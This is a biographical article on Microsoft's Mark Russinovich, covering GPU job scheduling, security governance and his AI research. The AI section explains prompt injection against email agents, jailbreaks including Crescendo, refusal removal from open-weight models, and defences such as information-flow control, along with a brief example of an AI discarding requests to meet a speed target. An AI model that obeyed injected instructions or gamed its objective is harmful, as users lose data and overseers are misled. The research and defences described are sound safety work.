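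### Singularity

Training a large AI model can occupy many graphics processors (GPUs) for days or weeks. A cloud provider may want to pause such a job when more urgent work arrives, or move it to spare machines elsewhere. But most training programs had no code for saving their progress, so stopping one meant restarting it from the beginning. Russinovich had worked on a similar problem in his doctorate, where he put checkpoints into the operating system so that applications would not need their own.

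*Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu et al., 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduler that can pause, move and resize training jobs without changes to their code. It intercepts every call that a training program makes to a GPU and passes it to a separate program, the device proxy, which operates the GPU. Because the training program never accesses the GPU directly, Singularity can switch it to a different one. This interception resembles the hooking in Regmon, but Singularity intercepts calls to the GPU's software libraries instead of calls to the kernel.

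A job usually consists of several workers, processes that share the training and regularly exchange results. Singularity moves a job in four steps.

1. The workers agree on a stopping point at which no results are in transit between them. They do this by attaching very small messages to the exchanges they already make.
2. Singularity saves each worker's complete state, including the exact instruction it has reached and the contents of the GPU memory it is using.
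3. It uploads this data to remote storage, leaving out duplicates, and the new machines download it.
4. A new device proxy repeats the calls that originally set up the GPU and puts the data back at the same memory addresses. The workers then reconnect and continue from the same instruction.

To shrink a job, Singularity makes several workers take turns on one GPU, while the number of workers visible to the program stays the same. One worker can fill almost all of a GPU's memory. Swapping 32 GB out and back in takes two to four seconds, while the calculation between swaps may take only a few hundred milliseconds. Singularity avoids most of the swapping because workers training copies of the same model all hold the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after each step. It keeps one copy on the GPU and updates it once for all of them. It periodically checks that the copies would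 have matched, and stops using the shortcut if they would not.

Shukla and colleagues tested seven models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. For most of them, intercepting the GPU calls slowed training by less than 3%. Sharing GPUs also slowed most of them by less than 3% beyond the slowdown expected from having fewer GPUs. Without the shortcut for updates, the overhead of sharing rose to 64% for BERT and 103% for GPT-2, both language models. Moving a job between two sets of 16 GPUs took 28 to 64 seconds for the five smallest models. The largest model ran on 32 GPUs and took 141 seconds to move, or 228 seconds to shrink onto 16.

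Those delays hardly matter in a job that lasts for days. But the tests do not show how much money the scheduler saved, and 32 GPUs is a very small sample of a system designed for hundreds of thousands. Russinovich is the last of the paper's 26 authors. Research groups often list a senior sponsor last, which would fit his post, but the order does not show which parts of the design were his.

### Rust and open-source security

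In September 2022 Russinovich wrote on Twitter that developers should stop starting new projects in C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in. He recommended Rust for work that needs a language without garbage collection, a form of automatic memory management that can slow a program down. He cited security and reliability. C and C++ largely rely on programmers to track which parts of memory a program may use, and a mistake can let an attacker read secrets or run code. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes before the program runs.

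Defenders of C++ replied that modern tools and coding rules catch many of these errors, and that companies have decades of working C++ code and far fewer programmers who know Rust than C++. The Confidential Consortium Framework is written in C++. Russinovich was talking only about new projects, so the existing code is not evidence against his view, but it makes switching harder because new code usually has to work with old code.

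Russinovich has also been involved in OpenSSF since the early discussions about whether the industry needed such a body. It brings companies together with the maintainers of open-source software, much of which every large company depends on. He became chair of its board at the start of 2026. Asked how he keeps Microsoft's interests from taking over, he said he had never seen a case where Microsoft wanted something from open source that nobody else did.

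In the same podcast he described a "rolling Y2K", a comparison to the 1990s rush to fix programs that could not handle the year 2000. Attackers can now use AI models to find flaws in existing software, and he thought defenders had weeks or months to find and fix them first. He had helped launch the Akrites Foundation to find and fix such flaws in open-source software.

Russinovich no longer edits code by hand and estimates that AI lets him produce it five to ten times faster. But he fears that companies will stop hiring beginners, who get less out of AI tools and learn less while using them. Azure is therefore trying out pairing new engineers with experienced ones.

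### The deputy CISO post

In May and June 2023 a Chinese hacking group known as Storm-0558 broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. According to GeekWire, the group accessed the mailboxes of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including senior US government officials. Exchange Online lets in users who present an access token, a digital pass that Microsoft signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key and used it to forge tokens.

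Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative that November. Two months later it disclosed that Russian state hackers had read executives' email. They had got in by trying likely passwords on an old test account that did not require multifactor authentication, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, published its report on the Exchange Online intrusion and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft expanded the initiative in May and said it would put security above everything else.

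One of the changes was a group of deputy chief information security officers (CISOs) under Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's CISO. Microsoft named 13 deputies in September 2024. Russinovich became deputy CISO for Azure and operating systems. Yonatan Zunger, who was already responsible for the safety and security of Microsoft's AI products, became deputy CISO for AI. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) explains that Tsyganskiy and the deputies form a Cybersecurity Governance Council responsible for the company's overall security risk, and that senior leaders' pay now depends partly on security.

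As deputy CISO, Russinovich is responsible for Azure, the core operating systems, and the engineering systems the whole company uses to build and release software. He reports both to Tsyganskiy and to Scott Guthrie, who runs the cloud and AI division. He told SecurityWeek that no single person could know all of Microsoft's products well enough to make every decision about risk. That is a good argument for appointing specialists, but this arrangement makes the person who leads Azure's architecture responsible for its security risks, and one of his two bosses runs the business that sells it. Tsyganskiy's separate line of authority is the main check on this. Russinovich still held both posts in June 2026, when the Sched listing for a conference keynote gave his titles as CTO, deputy CISO and Technical Fellow.

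In an interview published by Microsoft in early 2025, Russinovich said that people wrongly treat a system as secure until someone proves otherwise. He said companies should invest in prevention but assume that any system "can and will be breached", so they also need to limit the damage and get better at detecting intruders. Igor Sakhnov, the deputy CISO for identity, used the common security term for this approach, "assume breach", in the same interview. Russinovich also wants fixes to last, so that his teams do not have to return to the same problem every year.

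Outside specialists mostly welcomed Microsoft's first progress report, in September 2024. The security analyst Kevin Beaumont called it a good start, and Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, praised the new lines of accountability. Alex Stamos, security chief at SentinelOne, approved of the deputy CISO appointments but said he had seen no practical or technical improvements yet. He wanted Microsoft to publish a detailed account of how the Russian intruders got in. SentinelOne competes with Microsoft in security software, but his complaint was specific and Microsoft could have answered it.

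By April 2025, Microsoft rated five of the initiative's 28 objectives as nearly complete and 11 as significantly advanced. In the engineering systems, one of Russinovich's areas, 81% of the code branches used in live products required proof that a person was present for each change. Microsoft also fixed 73% of cloud vulnerabilities within its new, shorter time limits. These are the company's own figures. Most measure how widely it has introduced a safeguard, and they do not show whether intruders now find it harder to get in.

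As one of the changes, Microsoft used confidential computing to protect the service that signs access tokens for consumer accounts. It moved the service into confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole simulated computer the way an enclave protects a single program, and was moving the equivalent service for business accounts. Together with storing the keys in dedicated hardware, this was meant to block the methods Microsoft suspected Storm-0558 had used. Almost two years after the intrusion, the company still described those methods only as suspected.

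## The move into AI security research, 2023–2026

Russinovich's first paper about AI models themselves appeared in October 2023, almost a year before he became deputy CISO. Singularity, the year before, was about the machines that train models. He says the work on models came out of a sabbatical, the paid time off that Microsoft gives long-serving senior employees. He told OpenSSF that he spent part of his in 2023 travelling and seeing family, and part of it on AI. GPT-4 had come out recently, and he thought the field was still at a stage where "with just a few GPUs you can actually make a meaningful research contribution". He also wanted to try out AI coding assistants and learn about the models.

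A language model is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce text. In 2023, many people worried that these models had been trained on copyrighted works and might reproduce them. Russinovich wondered whether unlearning could prevent such infringement. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen material, without retraining it from the start. His first paper in this period was therefore about copyright, and his security research came later.

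### Making a model forget Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The two contributed equally. They chose the books because models had learned them so well that a sentence mentioning only Harry and a school was enough to make a model write about wizards.

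A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. Training a model on a book and penalising each correct prediction is the obvious way to make it forget the book, but this has two problems. First, most correct predictions have nothing to do with the book. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's ability to predict "my name is". Second, a model trained not to name Ron as Harry's best friend will name Hermione instead.

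Eldan and Russinovich needed to know what a model that had never read the books would have predicted. They could not untrain the model, but they could easily do the opposite and train a copy of it further on the books. Any word whose score rises in the copy probably depends on the books, so they lowered the scores of those words:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

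Here $v_{\text{baseline}}$ holds the original model's scores and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ holds the copy's. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so words whose scores fell in the copy keep their original scores. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers set it to 5.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the text is "Harry went back to class, where he saw". The original model scores "Ron" at 10, "Hermione" at 9 and "his" at 7 as the next word, and the copy scores them at 12, 11 and 6. The new score is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 for "Ron" and 9 − 5 × 2 = −1 for "Hermione". "His" keeps its score of 7 and becomes the new prediction.

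This alone did not work well enough. When the original model already gave "Ron" a very high probability, further training barely changed its score, leaving almost nothing to subtract. The full method therefore also replaces the books' distinctive terms.

1. GPT-4 reads passages from the books, lists names and expressions peculiar to them, and suggests ordinary substitutes. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball". The final list had about 1,500 entries.
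2. The original model reads the text with the substitutes in place and scores the possible next words. These scores serve as the baseline.
3. The copy reads the unaltered text and produces its own scores.
4. The formula combines the two sets, and the word with the highest result becomes the new "correct" answer at that point in the text.
5. The researchers train the original model on the unaltered text with these new answers.

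After 120 training steps, the model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability that it would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to practically zero, and it described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Its scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Eldan and Russinovich say the process took about one GPU-hour, but elsewhere in the paper they mention half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Meta used 184,000 GPU-hours to train the model.

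### Whether the knowledge was gone

Eldan and Russinovich wrote in the paper's abstract that the method "effectively" erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content, but later in the paper they reported some leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools and retained knowledge of the insult "Mudblood". They warned that cleverer questioning might find more leaks, and that books full of invented names were probably easier to remove than non-fiction. They published the model and invited others to test it.

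Adam Shostack, a security specialist at the University of Washington, tested the model because he was curious how it would handle phrases strongly associated with the books. To his surprise, it mentioned Harry Potter even in the warm-up tests meant to check his installation. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) counted two explicit mentions in ten queries. In one, the model correctly explained "muggle" as a term from the Harry Potter books but attributed the books to Terry Pratchett. Ten queries are too few to measure how often the model leaks, but enough to refute a claim of erasure. They don't refute the narrower finding, because the model produced only general knowledge of the kind Eldan and Russinovich had found themselves, and no passages from the books.

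*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that the model readily gave Harry Potter facts when prompted in Russian. The training had used English text, so it seems to have changed the model's responses to English prompts more than its stored knowledge.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this more systematically, using four models and two subjects, Harry Potter and United States senators. Before unlearning, the models were better at recalling facts with many connections to other facts. Eldan and Russinovich's method weakened this pattern, while a rival method that directly penalises the model for recalling the facts reversed it. The researchers then rewrote questions to name more of the connected people and things without changing what was asked. With the rewritten questions, correct recall after Eldan and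 Russinovich's method rose from 11% to 69%.

Shah and colleagues attribute the rise to the method suppressing the model's answers while leaving much of the underlying knowledge in place. This is more likely than the extra names acting as hints, because hints should also have helped under the rival method, where the same rewriting lowered recall from 13% to 4%.

Later work has taken other approaches. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that keeps its Harry Potter knowledge in a separate component, called a sink. With the sink switched off, the model performed like one retrained without the material. Russinovich himself turned to the more modest goal of stopping a model from repeating copyrighted text word for word. In 2025 he and Ahmed Salem, a Microsoft researcher and his most frequent co-author, published *Obliviate*, which he describes as a lightweight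 way to do this.

AI companies have not adopted unlearning to deal with copyright. Russinovich told OpenSSF that they never had an economic need for it, because they have licensed the material or settled lawsuits instead. Other researchers have taken more interest, and he said the paper had been cited about 400 times.

### Rules for an email assistant

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. It matters most for AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as a mailbox. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise messages about a project and send the summary to a manager. One message, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to forward a confidential email to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's message as text, and it may follow either.

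Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or add filters to catch them, but neither is guaranteed to work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will sometimes follow them anyway and restricts what it can then do. Russinovich is one of the paper's nine authors, all at Microsoft, who are listed alphabetically.

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data that stay with the data wherever they go. In this system, called FIDES, one label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and another lists the people who may read them. Anything the agent makes from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

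Before each action, ordinary program code checks the labels against fixed rules. An action with real consequences can go ahead only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data. Information can go only to people who are allowed to read it. The developer chooses which rules apply to each tool.

On their own, these rules would severely limit the assistant, because once it had read a single email from outside, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails away from the model that makes the decisions.

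1. The main model, which has seen only the user's request, asks for the emails.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the main model only their names.
3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The main model asks to send that variable to the manager. The action and the recipient depend only on the user's request, so the rules allow it, and FIDES inserts the summary and sends the message.

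The attacker's instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty. Some tasks require the main model to learn something from an email, such as whether the sender wants a meeting. For these, FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an instruction. The researchers did not test this feature.

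The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with attacks planted in the data. When an ordinary agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o without rules, 152 attacks succeeded. A filter that removes tools the task does not need reduced this to 20. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent, after the researchers excluded a few cases that AgentDojo had counted as successes but that broke no rule.

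So the rules provide the security, and FIDES lets an agent get more done under them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

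Even with FIDES, enforcing security kept the agent from completing almost half the banking tasks. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which is the behaviour an attacker exploits. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with the variables. OpenAI's o1, a better model, made fewer of these mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

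In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, again including Russinovich, argued that this comparison was unfair to agents that follow the rules. Real agents without such rules usually ask a person to approve every important action, so a fairer test, they argued, is how much an agent can do without asking. They built a new version, Prudentia, which tells the main model what the rules are so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of each job separately.

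With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. Reducing approvals is worthwhile because people who face constant requests start approving them without reading. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would reject any harmful request, which is doubtful for the same reason.

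Both systems depend on someone labelling the data correctly, and both assume that the user and the tools are trustworthy. Neither prevents model errors that aren't caused by an attack. An observer who can see the order of an agent's actions may also learn a little about the secret data that influenced them. Microsoft is not alone in taking this approach. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes CaMeL, which also separates planning from data processing, and a later version that covers several agents working together.

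AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they don't adapt as real attackers do. Russinovich also worked on LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants tried to trick an email assistant. According to Russinovich, the contest produced a collection of adaptive attacks for testing defences.

### Answers an attacker cannot trust

In a series of attack papers starting with *Crescendo* (with Salem and Eldan), Russinovich and his colleagues found, according to his summaries, that people can remove a model's safety training or bypass it with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what it should refuse. The group also works on defences. *SpecGuard* detects hidden triggers in a model without adding computation, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other.

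The removal of refusals is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), which he wrote alone, Russinovich conceded that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tried to make the resulting model worthless to them. He compared this to a honeypot, a decoy system that security staff set up for intruders. He decided against making the model unlearn dangerous knowledge because unlearning has known weaknesses, and cited his own Harry Potter paper as an example of that approach.

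During training, he simulated the removal of the model's refusals and, in that state, taught it to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a critical element wrong. Other training objectives kept the unaltered model close to its original behaviour. To test whether the simulation mattered, he first taught a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. The model trained under simulated attack produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% after. A model given ordinary training produced it in 78.31% of its answers before the attack and 0.14% after.

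He tested the defence on chemical and biological questions with eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of the answers from those seven contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. An ordinary reader can't tell from an answer that it is wrong, and acting on a wrong answer in these fields is expensive.

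Russinovich sometimes defeated the defence by questioning the model repeatedly, recovering a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on one model and 62.5% on another. An attacker with a separate source of information can undo much of the defence's effect. The defence does not protect against jailbreaks of the unaltered model, and it is useless if the developer has already published an undefended version.

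The measurements are also uncertain, because an AI model judged most of the answers. When Russinovich adjusted the results to match an expert's judgements, the estimated benefit fell by about half. Wrong procedures can also be dangerous. In one check, 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have increased the danger, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Someone who innocently downloads an altered copy could also get false answers stated confidently. Russinovich acknowledged these problems and said the method was not ready for safe deployment.

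### His views on AI risk

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), Russinovich, Salem, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Yonatan Zunger treated hallucination (confident false statements), prompt injection and jailbreaks as inherent risks of language models, and discussed what companies can realistically do about them. Prompt injection may be inherent in the model, but in his own group's tests of email assistants, the rules around the model stopped every attack.

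He also co-wrote *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) with a large group led by Blake Bullwinkel and Amanda Minnich. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to test it. Russinovich describes the paper as a common vocabulary for threats and a set of practical lessons for testing at scale. Microsoft was examining its own products, so its choice of what to test and report shaped the lessons.

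Hallucination seems to annoy him most. He told OpenSSF that he had asked all the main chatbots what he would speak about at a Microsoft conference, and every one got it at least slightly wrong. One listed keynotes from two years earlier. He cited HalluHard, a test covering research, health, law and coding, and said that the best model hallucinated about 30% of the time even with web search. He concluded that hallucinations "are not going to go away". But HalluHard's questions were deliberately hard, so 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. Nor does a high rate in 2026 prove that the problem is permanent.

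For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Salem used a program to check the bibliographies of papers accepted at leading AI and security conferences. They found that invented citations were rare overall, but a surprising share of the papers contained several, which the reviewers had missed.

Russinovich also thinks computers will have to stop trusting AI agents by name. An agent's identity should be "what, not who", meaning its model, training data, tools and current task. The confidential computing hardware he has promoted at Azure could provide proof of these, which would expose a substituted model or an altered task. This proof would not make the agent behave well, since a genuine model on an approved task can still be misled by an email from an attacker.

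### His views on software work

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (2026), Russinovich and his Microsoft colleague Scott Hanselman argued that judgement, taste, checking and an understanding of whole systems matter more as code becomes easier to produce. In the OpenSSF interview, Russinovich described the engineer's remaining job as being an architect and reviewer who decides what to ask AI for and checks what it produces.

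He argued that this job will last because instructions to an AI are never complete, since a complete specification would be the code itself, and the model fills the gaps, sometimes absurdly. He described an experiment at Berkeley in which an AI had to write a database that ran as fast as possible. The AI kept one component fast under heavy load by discarding requests, which nobody had told it not to do. He said he did not "ever" expect AI to build a complex system perfectly from a specification without an expert's oversight.

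The example shows that someone has to check the result, but it is weaker support for "ever". Human programmers also work from incomplete instructions. They manage by asking questions and knowing what customers usually want, and models may learn to do the same. Russinovich acknowledged that models might stop making that mistake within a few years. His own experience also suggests rapid change. A year before the interview, he still had to edit code by hand, and earlier AI tools had made him at most twice as fast.

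The same uncertainty affects Azure's trial of pairing beginners with senior engineers. Russinovich and Hanselman want the senior engineers to make beginners work through difficult bugs themselves, so that the industry still has experts in ten years. Russinovich hopes AI can shorten the path from novice to senior engineer from a decade to two or three years, but said this "remains to be seen". Companies will need fewer such experts if models come to need much less supervision in that time, but otherwise those that stopped hiring beginners will have nobody to check the code.
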